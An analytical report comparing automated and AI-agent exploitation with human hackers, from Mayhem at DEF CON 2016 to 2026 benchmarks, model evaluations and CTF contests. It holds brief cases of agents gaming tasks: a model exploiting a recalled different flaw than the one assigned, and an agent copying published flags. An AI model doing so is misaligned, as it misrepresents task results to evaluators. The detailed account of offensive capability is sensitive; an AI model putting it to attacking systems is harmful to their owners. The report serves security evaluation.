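Mike Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, said in a statement (DARPA, 2016) that it would be shocking if Mayhem finished anywhere but last at DEF CON. But he said he would be watching the first few minutes, "when automation can have an advantage".

Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The winner, PPP, which has its roots at Carnegie Mellon, scored 113,555, and the team just above Mayhem scored 73,368. The organisers, LegitBS (2016), noted that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. Brumley, who helped create Mayhem and was also PPP's faculty mentor, writes that it was beating some teams on two of the three days.

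The gap of less than 2% between Mayhem and the next team may make the match look closer than it was. The organisers had adopted DARPA's format, which gave every team points just for keeping its programs running, and the final scores don't show how much of Mayhem's total came from successful hacking.

Technical faults hurt Mayhem. Teams received recordings of the network traffic reaching their programs, which can reveal how rivals are attacking. Tyler Nighswander, who worked on Mayhem and also played for PPP, tells Vamosi in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?* that the recordings had the sender and receiver swapped, so an attack by PPP on Mayhem looked like an attack by Mayhem on PPP. The human players noticed and switched them back. Mayhem could not recognise the mistake, and a faster Mayhem would have misread the same data sooner. Rebert spent much of a night fixing the problem, after which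 Mayhem found a few more crashes.

Nobody had tested Mayhem with the DEF CON system beforehand. DARPA had kept its own software secret in case somebody found a weakness in it, so the DEF CON organisers had to build a separate version meant to work the same way. They also made a mistake that stopped every team's submitted exploits from running again in each round as intended, and they had to rescore the game afterwards.

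The rules, however, favoured Mayhem. DEF CON teams normally run their own servers and face many kinds of software. LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) explains that in 2016 every program ran on DECREE, and teams submitted their work through the same interfaces as in DARPA's contest. The human players had to learn an unfamiliar system, although they had months of warning and some built their own tools for it. The organisers also let Mayhem's builders help it, as Rebert did, so Mayhem came last even with some human insight.

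### A hundred easy programs or a dozen hard ones

Nighswander's other explanation is the difficulty of the programs. He remembers about a hundred in DARPA's final, mostly easy or of medium difficulty (there were actually 82), and a dozen or fewer at DEF CON, all very hard. A team working through 82 programs one at a time in nine hours would have less than seven minutes for each. With a dozen programs and about 48 hours, it would have around four hours for each, long enough for an expert to understand one properly.

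In terms of the formula for repeated tries, DARPA's final had many targets on which a quick automatic attempt had a reasonable chance of success. Even there, the most successful attacker, Mechanical Phish, exploited only 15 of the 82 programs. At DEF CON, each try probably had a far lower chance of success, and there were few other targets.

Mayhem's speed had already proved useful in an earlier study with many more targets. Brumley reports that it examined all 37,391 programs available for Debian, a version of Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that let an attacker run commands, at a cost of $21 per exploit. At most 0.7% of the programs yielded such an exploit, but no human team could have checked them all. Brumley contrasts Mayhem with a hacker called Loki, who won $145,000 in 2016 for breaking into three major web browsers and then played for the team that came third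 at DEF CON. Loki's exploits cost over 2,000 times as much as Mayhem's, but they would have worked on an estimated 85% of the world's computers.

In a few cases, machines succeeded on hard problems as well as easy ones. During the DEF CON match, PPP's players found a bug that looked too awkward to exploit. One of them, George Hotz, was still working on it when Mayhem began attacking PPP with an exploit for the same bug. The exploit had several stages and depended on tracking the program's exact state, which Brumley says was too complicated for a person to follow. In DARPA's final, one of the systems demonstrated a version of a famous flaw in the mail program Sendmail. Walker told Communications of the ACM that researchers had published papers on why automated tools could not find it.

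In both cases, the difficulty may have been in following many precise steps, which a computer can do quickly and without mistakes. Brumley thinks people are better than machines at abstraction, intuition and creativity, and points out that a machine looks only for the kinds of flaws someone programmed it to find. Mayhem could therefore be better than PPP at some hard problems and have no chance on others.

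Human insight and machine speed also worked well together. Shellphish was the only team to qualify for both contests, and at DEF CON it ran Mechanical Phish alongside its human players. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the system recorded how the players used each program and started its own search from there. Of the vulnerabilities the team found, the system found more than half this way, including some it could not have reached without the players' input. However, the team finished tenth, and nobody knows where its players would have finished without the system.

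Speed also helped defenders at DEF CON. All repaired programs became public, and PPP and other teams sometimes copied Mayhem's repairs instead of writing their own, so one good automatic repair could protect several competing teams. Nighswander explains that the teams trusted Mayhem not to have hidden a back door in its repairs, but could not assume the same of a human rival.

It is unclear from the match how much of Mayhem's defeat was due to the harder programs. Faults hurt Mayhem in that single game, but the rules and its builders helped it, and nobody can say which effect was larger. There is also no human score for DARPA's 82 programs, because people were not allowed to play. PPP might have beaten Mayhem on those too, or might have run out of time before opening most of them.

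## Automatic exploit generation, from known flaws to new ones

A fuzzer's task ends when it makes a program crash, which usually means that the program read or wrote memory it should not have touched. To turn that flaw into an exploit, an attacker has to use it to control what the program does next, despite defences designed to prevent this. Often this is impossible, and Mayhem produced exploits for only a small fraction of the bugs it found in Debian's programs.

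Since Mayhem, Brumley has tried to measure how far AI models get towards a working exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into a series of steps. The attacker reaches the faulty code, triggers the flaw, gains limited control inside one part of the program, extends that control past the barriers around it, and finally runs their own code. A fuzzer can trigger the flaw, but Lee and Brumley consider the later steps a separate skill that requires a deep understanding of how the program arranges its memory.

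### The first exploit generators

Whenever a software maker fixes a flaw, the fix gives attackers a hint about it. According to Zero Day Clock's *The Collapse*, the researcher Halvar Flake built BinDiff in 2004 to show where a flaw was by comparing the program before and after the fix. An expert still had to work out how to exploit the flaw.

Brumley and colleagues automated more of this work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008). Their system used the unpatched and patched versions of a program to generate exploits, and it succeeded for five Microsoft programs. It relied on the patch adding a missing input check, and an input that merely crashed the unpatched version could count as an exploit.

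In *AEG* (2011), Avgerinos and colleagues generated exploits without needing a patch. Their system searched 14 open-source projects and produced 16 exploits that took control of a program, two of them for previously unknown vulnerabilities. But it could handle only two kinds of memory error. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out that exploit generators have often assumed a particular kind of flaw, a fixed form of exploit or a system with some of its defences turned off. A generator built on such assumptions can't succeed outside them, however fast it runs.

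### What AI models can do with a known flaw

Language models do not depend on a fixed list of assumptions like this. Two benchmarks from May 2026 test how far they get when somebody else has already found the flaw.

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. For each one, the model gets the source code, a short description and the patch, but no example of an attack. V8's usual defences stay on. Automatic checks then measure how many of 16 capabilities the model achieves, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Each model has three runs of up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one action.

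All nine models could reach the faulty code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws. Only Claude Mythos Preview regularly produced full exploits, succeeding on 18 flaws. The other eight, all publicly available, produced none in the main test, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced one when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool. Every model had the patch, which identified the flaw's location. For a well-defended program like V8, knowing the location is evidently only part of the insight an attacker needs.

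Mythos Preview's runs cost an average of $204 each. Three runs on each of 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it exploited, including the cost of failed runs. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws.

ExploitGym is much larger, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent gets an input that triggers the flaw, but by default no patch. It succeeds if it retrieves a hidden string that only unauthorised code could read and an AI judge agrees that it used the intended flaw. With a two-hour limit and the standard defences turned off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview's total fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's to 21. Those defences, which are years or decades old, stopped most of the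 exploits without anyone having to react to an attack.

### More time or a better model

Wang and colleagues also gave two models six hours per flaw. Claude Opus 4.6, the weaker one, reached about 15 successes within half an hour and then made almost no progress, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours.

Lee and Brumley draw a similar conclusion about the weaker models on ExploitBench. If those models had only needed more turns, most failed runs should have used all 300. Instead, the runs stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left, so Lee and Brumley attribute the failures to a limit in the models' reasoning.

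However, an agent may also give up too soon. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested this in *Stopping Is Not the Limit* by making two open-weight models continue for up to 2,000 turns. When allowed to stop, the models had ended more than 90% of their runs early. Continuing raised the average number of capabilities, out of 16, from 3.1 to 4.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and from 3.0 to 5.4 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. On 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, MiMo's score rose from 32% to 53%, and to 67% in a modified set-up. GPT-5.5 had scored 59% on the same flaws in 300 turns.

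So Lee and Brumley's argument is weaker than it looks, and persistence can make up for some lack of insight. But DeepSeek's gains shrank quickly, from an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200 to 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Continuing also helped it about half as much on the flaws that Mythos Preview had not fully exploited.

The agents were poor judges of when to stop. In 10.6% of cases where DeepSeek declared a capability impossible, it later achieved that capability. Its success rate was 21.8% in runs without such a declaration, so the declarations were somewhat informative. But an agent that always stops after making one will abandon some searches that would have worked.

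SRE-Bench allows a cleaner comparison between giving a model more attempts and using a better model. It tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, which an attacker must also do to learn from a patch to closed software. The programs are private, so a model cannot have memorised them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Four attempts would have solved about 96% if the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 88.0% in a single attempt, more than the earlier model solved in four.

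### From 100% to 39%

OpenAI rates Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests of exploitation, which OpenAI ran without the safeguards that ordinary users face:

| Test | What the model gets | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws, with patches | 78.5% | 100% |
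| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 20 recently disclosed flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws, with inputs that trigger them | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | Source code of 22 targets | 4.5% | 45.5% |

OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score is too high because the model may have learned about old flaws during training. On one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different known flaw and used that to run its own code. ExploitBench changes details such as memory addresses between checks, so an answer copied from a published exploit fails, but a model can still recall a known flaw and exploit it.

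To reduce the problem, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39%. The two tests also differ in other ways, so recall may not account for all of the missing 61 points.

One difference is the scoring. The original test gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds, and partial credit for lower steps on the ladder. The new score measures how often the model ran its own code. Since 39% of 20 is not a whole number, the score must be an average, probably over repeated attempts. If Astra had a 39% chance on every attempt at every flaw, it would exploit about 92% of the flaws within five attempts. If it always succeeded on some flaws and never on others, five attempts would be no better than one. The change in scoring could therefore explain most of the gap or hardly any of it. On SRE-Bench, repeated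 attempts helped much less than they would have if each attempt were independent, which suggests something in between.

The targets changed too. The new test includes official releases of Chrome as well as V8 by itself. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow a full exploit, so the highest possible score could be well below 100%.

Recall of known flaws probably still matters. OpenAI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 70% on ExploitBench and only 22% on ExploitGym. That gap is consistent with ExploitBench's flaws being unusually familiar to the model, but ExploitGym is also a different test and gives no credit for partial progress. Astra cannot have memorised flaws that became public after its training, so the 39% is good evidence that it can work out exploits for itself, though it may have used general techniques learned from older exploits, as a human expert would.

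More searching does not seem to explain Astra's lead over Sol either. Sol scored 5.5% partly because of the 300-turn limit, and it reached 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed the limits. That is still less than a third of Astra's score, and Astra used far fewer output tokens.

Recall can serve an attacker as well as understanding. Schneier on Security's *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recognised a published flaw during a simulated attack and wrote an exploit without looking it up or revising its code. The model needed almost no search because it had learned from other people's work. Such an exploit works only on unpatched systems.

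### Flaws that nobody had disclosed

An agent given a known flaw to exploit sometimes finds another one. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 of ExploitGym's hidden strings, 69 of them by using a different flaw from the intended one. GPT-5.5 retrieved 210, 90 of them by using a different flaw. Wang and colleagues think agents may have already known about some of these flaws, because the test uses old versions of the software. In most of the cases they examined by hand, though, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying.

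Astra did something similar with current software during the June–August test, when it found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company was reporting both to the software's maintainers. Sandbox Bench is a better test of this ability, since all but one of its flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 of the benchmark's 22 targets, and Sol succeeded on one.

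OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a widely used browser and the kernel of an operating system. They supplied source code and standard research tools but no ideas about where to look. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself at once. It broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, although that version lacked some of the defences that ordinary users have. Adapting the exploit to the official release took another 12 hours. The kernel took less than 12 hours. It is unclear how much the parallel copies helped, but a weaker model with the same number of copies might have found nothing; Sol found almost nothing on Sandbox Bench.

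Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated Astra on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's own browser result, but the two groups may have used different targets, budgets or definitions of "fully hardened".

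In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which it believed that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The group had planned to use the exploit against many victims at once.

### When a rumour is enough

Most attackers do not need a zero-day if they can act quickly on someone else's discovery. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, wrote that after a fix for a security flaw appeared in public for discussion, his website began receiving probes for that type of flaw within about ten minutes (summarised in Willison, 2026). Such discussions normally take a few days, with a release in a week or two.

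Madhavapeddy then tried the search himself. One AI model refused the task, but agents running on another found the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier on Security, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, 2026). He could therefore have attacked other people's systems well before the patch came out.

A rumour about a flaw narrows the search for it, as a patch does, but less precisely. If a program has a thousand places where the flaw might be and the rumour rules out all but ten, each check is a hundred times more likely to succeed. An agent that can check ten places in a few minutes doesn't need a more precise hint.

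The evidence for this is still thin. Automated scanners probe public websites for common flaws all the time, so the ten-minute interval might be a coincidence, and a probe is not a successful attack. Madhavapeddy's experiment involved a single flaw. A commenter on Hacker News asked how often an agent would find a real bug after hearing a made-up rumour, but nobody in the discussion had run that comparison. If made-up rumours worked nearly as well, most of the insight would be coming from the agent, and keeping fixes secret would offer little protection. The original discovery also suggests that the insight comes from the agent, because whoever reported the flaw had found it with Claude Fable, another of Anthropic's models.

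Another commenter pointed out that experts have always worked backwards from patches and overheard remarks, but thought that many more people can now do it, including those who attack the whole internet indiscriminately. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* mentions a research team that quickly reproduced hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information in September 2025. A year later, Schneier wrote on his blog, Schneier on Security, that attackers would have exploits as soon as an update was published, so users now had to install it "immediately".

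Speed matters so much here because an exploit has to be ready before the target installs the fix. Suppose a company installs a fix seven days after its release. An attacker who needs ten days to develop an exploit is too late, while one who needs an hour has almost the whole week to use it. Cutting that hour to a minute would add very little. Once attackers are that fast, the outcome depends mostly on how quickly the company installs the fix.

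This applies best to flaws that are easy to exploit once someone knows where they are. On ExploitBench, eight models could not produce a full exploit in the main test even with the patch, so greater speed would not have helped them meet the deadline. Astra would probably have met it for some of the same flaws. Every attacker gets the same hint from a disclosure, but speed helps only those with enough insight to build an exploit from it.

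### How quickly attackers use new flaws

A reader of Schneier on Security cites a figure from M-Trends, an annual report by Google's security company Mandiant, that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability is now minus seven days. The mean can be negative only if time is measured from a public event, such as the release of a fix, and earlier attacks count as negative. The average then mixes zero-days with attacks that followed a disclosure.

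A few zero-days can greatly change such an average. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the fix and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, even though defenders had ten days to protect themselves against nine of the ten flaws. The median, the middle value, is plus ten days.

Figures like this also leave out flaws that nobody exploited, which are most of them, so they are a poor guide to the danger from a typical flaw. They can also exaggerate a recent speed-up. A flaw disclosed last month cannot yet have a delay of six months, so the slow cases are missing from the newest data. Undetected attacks can make the delay look longer than it was, because the first attack anyone notices may come long after the real first one.

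To find out how much AI has sped up attacks after a disclosure, researchers would need to measure the time from the release of a fix to the first attack, counting only flaws that nobody had exploited before the fix was released. An average of minus seven days does not measure this, because it is negative due to attacks that happened before the fix existed, when attackers still had to find the flaw themselves or learn of it from someone who had.

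## AI agents against human teams in hacking contests, 2025 and 2026

Hacking contests are more informative than statistics on real attacks, which rarely show how long the attackers worked or what they failed to break into. In a contest, people and AI agents attempt the same problems under the same time limit, and the organisers record who solved what and when.

Most contests use a format called Jeopardy, in which the organisers publish a set of separate puzzles, each with its own hidden flag. A team that submits the flag gets all the puzzle's points, and there is no partial credit. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, describe a contest they ran in which easy puzzles were worth 300 points, medium ones 500 and hard ones 1,000. Other contests lower a puzzle's value as more teams solve it. At BSidesSF, a long-running contest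 in San Francisco, the hardest puzzles can be worth ten times as much as the easiest, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026).

Hacking contests often use time only to break ties. Under that rule, a team that solves 19 equally valuable puzzles in an hour loses to one that solves 20 in two days. An AI can therefore lead on speed while trailing on the number of puzzles solved, or the reverse. Neither lead can establish a decisive advantage in hacking, because the puzzles stay the same throughout the contest and no defender repairs them.

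### Fast starts in 2025

In March 2025, Palisade Research and the hacking-training company Hack The Box ran a contest called AI vs. Humans. It had 20 puzzles, mostly about breaking codes and working out what programs do. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20. The best agent, CAI, came 20th, which put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams but only the top 13% of the 158 that solved anything (Shapira, 2026, *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*).

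Anthropic entered its model Claude in the same contest. Claude also solved 19 puzzles but finished 30th of 161 teams, partly because the researcher running it was moving house and started it 32 minutes late. Several copies of Claude worked on different puzzles at once, and it kept pace with the fastest human team for about its first 17 minutes. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have finished 22nd if it had started on time.

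No AI team solved the last puzzle, but about 14% of the human teams did. That is roughly 21 teams, the same number that would have finished ahead of Claude if it had started on time. If they were mostly the same teams, more speed would have gained Claude very little, because most of the teams ahead of it had solved a puzzle that it couldn't.

Palisade's second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 puzzles, many of which required players to interact with remote machines. Most builders had not prepared their agents for that. CAI solved 20 puzzles and finished 859th of 8,129 teams, while the other agents solved between two and five. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAI had ranked as high as 22nd during the contest. An agent would also drop in the rankings if its builders switched it off early, so the drop alone does not prove that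 CAI had reached its limit.

In an Airbnb contest in June, Claude solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour, which put it in fourth place out of about 180 teams. Over the next two days it solved only two more and fell to 39th. We would expect this pattern if Claude had a good chance of solving some puzzles and almost no chance of solving the rest.

Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifying round, two of the hardest contests, so its speed didn't help there. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so Claude's result there was not unusually weak. By August, language models could contribute even at the DEF CON final. Include Security reports that they did much of the work on two challenges but weren't particularly useful for the others.

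### NeuroGrid

The largest direct comparison took place in November 2025, when Hack The Box gave human-only teams and AI teams the same 36 puzzles and 72 hours to solve them. 958 human teams and 120 AI teams attempted at least one puzzle. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* gives these ratios:

| Teams compared | AI solve rate ÷ human solve rate | AI speed ÷ human speed |
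|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 10% of each group | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% of each group | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The best human team solved all 36 puzzles. The best AI team solved 32, and no AI team solved three of the other four. Hack The Box concludes that AI makes elite teams much faster but not much more capable.

The 3.2 ratio overstates the AI teams' strength because over half of the human teams tried puzzles but solved none. Among teams that solved at least one puzzle, the AI teams solved 27% of the puzzles and the human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Hack The Box also calculated the 3.2 by averaging the ratios for individual puzzles, so a few puzzles that hardly any human team solved can raise it a lot.

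The AI teams' lead in solve rate narrows among stronger teams partly because the number of puzzles is limited. If good human teams already solve 24 of 36 puzzles, an AI team can solve at most one and a half times as many, but there is no such limit on how much faster it can be. Even in the top 5%, the AI teams had a clearly higher solve rate than the human teams, though this group included only about six AI teams, so the figures are uncertain. The best human team had a higher solve rate than the best AI team, but that comparison favors the humans because their best team came from a pool of 958, compared with 120 for the AI teams.

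The speed figures are harder to interpret. By Hack The Box's measure, the median time of the teams that solved each puzzle, AI teams overall were 43% faster, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average. Both could be true if some AI teams were very slow. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the weaker AI teams took 12.5% longer than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in loops.

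Measured solve times also depend on when the clock starts. If it starts at the beginning of the contest, a team that runs agents on all 36 puzzles at once will look faster than one that works through them one at a time, even if each agent is no faster than a person. That would still be a real advantage of AI, but it would come from having more workers.

The AI teams also had human help. A player known as 0ca, whose system came fifth, describes the event as a contest between autonomous agents, while Hack The Box says the same teams had "human-in-the-loop oversight". *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) fits both descriptions. 0ca solved no puzzles by hand, but launched the agents, noticed when they stopped, and encouraged them to try something new when they gave up. Five of the solutions came from working with the agents more interactively.

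0ca also decided which models to use. A free model running on six machines solved eight puzzles. Stronger models then solved most of the others, and a coding agent that 0ca first tried on the last day solved four more, two of them hard. 0ca regretted not using the best models on the hard puzzles sooner. The AI teams' scores therefore depended partly on people's judgement and budgets. Hack The Box's figures do not separate teams that only supervised their agents from teams that did more.

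### Claims of 3,600-fold speed

CAI won the AI side of NeuroGrid. Its developers, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, write that it works 3,600 times faster than humans. They also give a figure of 11 times "overall", which comes from adding up the average times that CAI and human players took on 54 puzzles. Their totals by difficulty show where even that number comes from:

| Difficulty | CAI | Humans | Human time ÷ CAI time |
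|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 18 minutes | 9 days 21 hours | 799 |
| Easy | 7 hours 21 minutes | 7 hours 11 minutes | 0.98 |
| Medium | 8 hours 17 minutes | 4 days 2 hours | 12 |
| Hard | 10 hours 32 minutes | 9 hours 36 minutes | 0.91 |
| Insane | 4 hours 47 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes | 0.65 |

People apparently took almost ten days to solve the very easy puzzles and three hours to solve the hardest ones. The human times therefore probably include long periods when nobody was working, such as the days before a casual player started a puzzle. Different people may also have attempted the easy and hard puzzles, since only experts are likely to finish the hardest ones.

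The very easy puzzles account for two thirds of the human time. Without them, CAI's speed advantage falls from 11 times to 3.8 times. Without the medium puzzles as well, CAI was slightly slower than the humans. Its largest speed advantage in any category was 938 times, in forensics, so the figure of 3,600 times must come from a narrower selection, perhaps a single puzzle.

In the same paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI solved puzzles 37% faster than elite human teams in live contests. This figure is a much better guide to its speed against experts, because those teams were trying to finish quickly. But comparing completion times leaves out any puzzle the AI never solves.

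### Better models and better tools

Tang and colleagues' contest lasted 24 hours and had 17 puzzles, written for the event so that no solutions existed online. Of the 95 participants, 41 joined the study and could use an AI assistant. Tang and colleagues also ran four autonomous agents on the same puzzles, each with three models, and allowed up to three attempts per puzzle.

The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Tang and colleagues put its running time at roughly four hours and its cost at about $95. However, their averages for each type of puzzle add up to almost 15 hours for the whole set, so the four-hour figure probably leaves out much of the time the agent spent on puzzles it failed to solve.

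The human participants could use an AI assistant that offered the same models as the agents, so the contest did not compare AI with unaided people. Tang and colleagues think many participants did worse than the agents because they gave the assistant poor instructions or too little information. A person who has to pass every result back and forth also slows the model down.

The best agent solved 12 of the 17 puzzles when it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, spending an average of 52 minutes on each. The same agent solved three when it used the older and weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, and spent more than three hours on each. The weaker model often repeated its first steps, so more time would probably have helped little.

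The agents' tools also affected their scores. With Sonnet 4.5, the four agents solved 12, 11, 7 and 3 puzzles. The two best could install new tools and type commands directly, as a human player would. The other two had to use a fixed set of tools, and one of them failed at web puzzles because its network tool could not sustain an exchange with a website. An agent's low score may therefore be weak evidence about its model's insight.

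Small amounts of human help were also valuable. The best agent's developers later gave it occasional hints on the five puzzles it had failed. It solved two of them, which would have put it in first place with 5,700 points. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen on a machine without one. A person told it to read the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking more widely through the code. The agent did the remaining work itself. The higher score isn't a fair contest result, because the developers knew which puzzles had gone wrong and had extra time. But it shows that an agent can be missing only one idea and still not find it with more effort.

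### When the best teams all use AI

By 2026, strong human teams that did not use AI were becoming hard to find. At BSidesSF in 2025, only the winner came close to solving every puzzle. In 2026, 16 of 688 teams solved all 52, though the puzzles were not much easier. Include Security's player, who came fifth in 2025, estimated that the same unaided performance would earn about 75th place in 2026.

Speed determined the ranking among teams that solved every puzzle. The winner, Veria Labs, ran several different models on each puzzle at once, while another model passed useful discoveries between them. A small model quickly solved the easiest puzzles, and a slower one reasoned more deeply about the others. Different models are also less likely than copies of one model to share the same blind spots.

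Speed decided first place at BSidesSF only because the models already had enough insight to solve every puzzle. A team could then improve its position by paying for more agents. Michael Debono of the security company OtterSec complains that a Jeopardy ranking now "increasingly measures token budget rather than skill" (Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*). Include Security adds that puzzles that AI cannot solve still decide the winner at harder contests.

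The results of Hack The Box's 2026 contest for companies support the same conclusion. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, agents had their own accounts in 17 of the top 25 teams but only 33 of the top 100. These accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags. AI's minimum contribution was therefore 4.2%, because people could also have used AI and submitted flags from their own accounts. Hack The Box warns that the figures do not prove that agents made the teams better, since strong teams may simply have adopted them first.

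The median solve in this series of contests fell from 26.1 hours after the start in 2024 to 13.8 hours in 2026. The number of teams that solved every puzzle rose from two to 15. But the puzzles, players and tools also changed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from AI.

In July 2026, an AI reached the finals of Codegate, a major hacking contest in Seoul, for the first time and came 18th in the general division. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports the view that AI still cannot match human strategy and judgement on complex problems. The article also reports that skilful combinations of several AI models decided who won, so the AI entrant lost to people who were using AI themselves.

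Some organisers have tried to preserve a human-only comparison. LakeCTF, a contest in Switzerland, banned language models, and UMassCTF (2026) offered an "Old Fashioned" division with the same puzzles as its regular one. Comparing two such divisions could give a good measure of what AI adds, if players follow the rules and teams of similar ability enter both.

### Old patterns and new puzzles

Agents may do well on a puzzle because they have seen something like it before. Shapira describes CTFusion, a study that tested three models on old public puzzles and in five live contests. Their average success rate was 14.4% on the old puzzles and 6.3% on the new ones. Harder puzzles in the live contests could explain some of that gap. But when the researchers gave one agent access to the web, its score on the old puzzles nearly doubled, and its records contained 63 cases of it copying a flag directly.

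Experienced players told Include Security that AI struggles most with puzzles that resemble few published ones or involve poorly documented software. That suggests the agents depend heavily on familiar patterns, though so do human experts. The best human players in Palisade's first contest credited their success to knowing common techniques.

The models in most of these contests are now old. 0ca notes that Claude models could solve 20% of a standard set of puzzles at the start of a ten-month period in 2025 and 86% by the end. All the contests took place before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Organisers have also begun to design puzzles to resist the latest models, so a lower score in a later contest would not necessarily mean that the AI had less insight.

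Mayhem finished last against human teams at DEF CON in 2016. Georgia Tech reports that Blue Water, a team that included nine of the university's students and researchers, won the 2026 final with 578,103 points against 454,797 for the runner-up. The published result does not allow a similar comparison between AI and people because it does not separate people's work from that of any AI they used. The qualifying round in May allowed AI as long as people led the work, and one Brazilian team has described its experience.

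In one puzzle, the team had a radio recording that supposedly came from a classroom voting system. They correctly separated it into 68 short tones and looked for students' names and answers. The tones seemed to fit a scale of 32 steps, so the team set AI agents to try many ways of turning those steps into text, but none worked. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) explains that the scale had close to 256 steps, each tone stood directly for a character, and the recording contained no names or answers. The agents could not find the message while they kept to the team's assumptions, however many combinations they tried.

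Another puzzle required an eight-character code that was missing from some printed network data. There were about 4.3 billion possibilities. A former student on the team noticed that the data included a checksum, a number calculated from all the data including the missing part, which ruled out all but about 34,800 codes. At 50 tries a second, a computer can test those in under 12 minutes, while testing all 4.3 billion would take 2.7 years. Two early attempts failed because the team had assumed the wrong time for another missing part of the data, which produced the wrong list of codes. An AI agent worked out the correct time, and the team then found the code.

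## AI agents on simulated company networks

Each contest puzzle can be solved on its own, but an attacker taking over a company's network has to complete dozens of steps in a workable order, across many machines, and recover when a step fails. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI agents can do this by having them attempt whole attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

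AISI limits each run to a certain number of tokens, the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes. It has tried many models on the same ranges and recorded how far they got as they used their tokens. Its results can therefore help separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of a better model.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. AISI built a 32-step route through it, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The agent starts with access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, although its first study of the simulation, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14.

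That study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. In April 2026, AISI added Claude Mythos Preview, as it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. These are some of the averages:

| Model | Tokens per run | Average steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 |
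| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished it in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few runs, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. But the later version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. The most recent models in the first study had averaged fewer than two of the range's seven steps.

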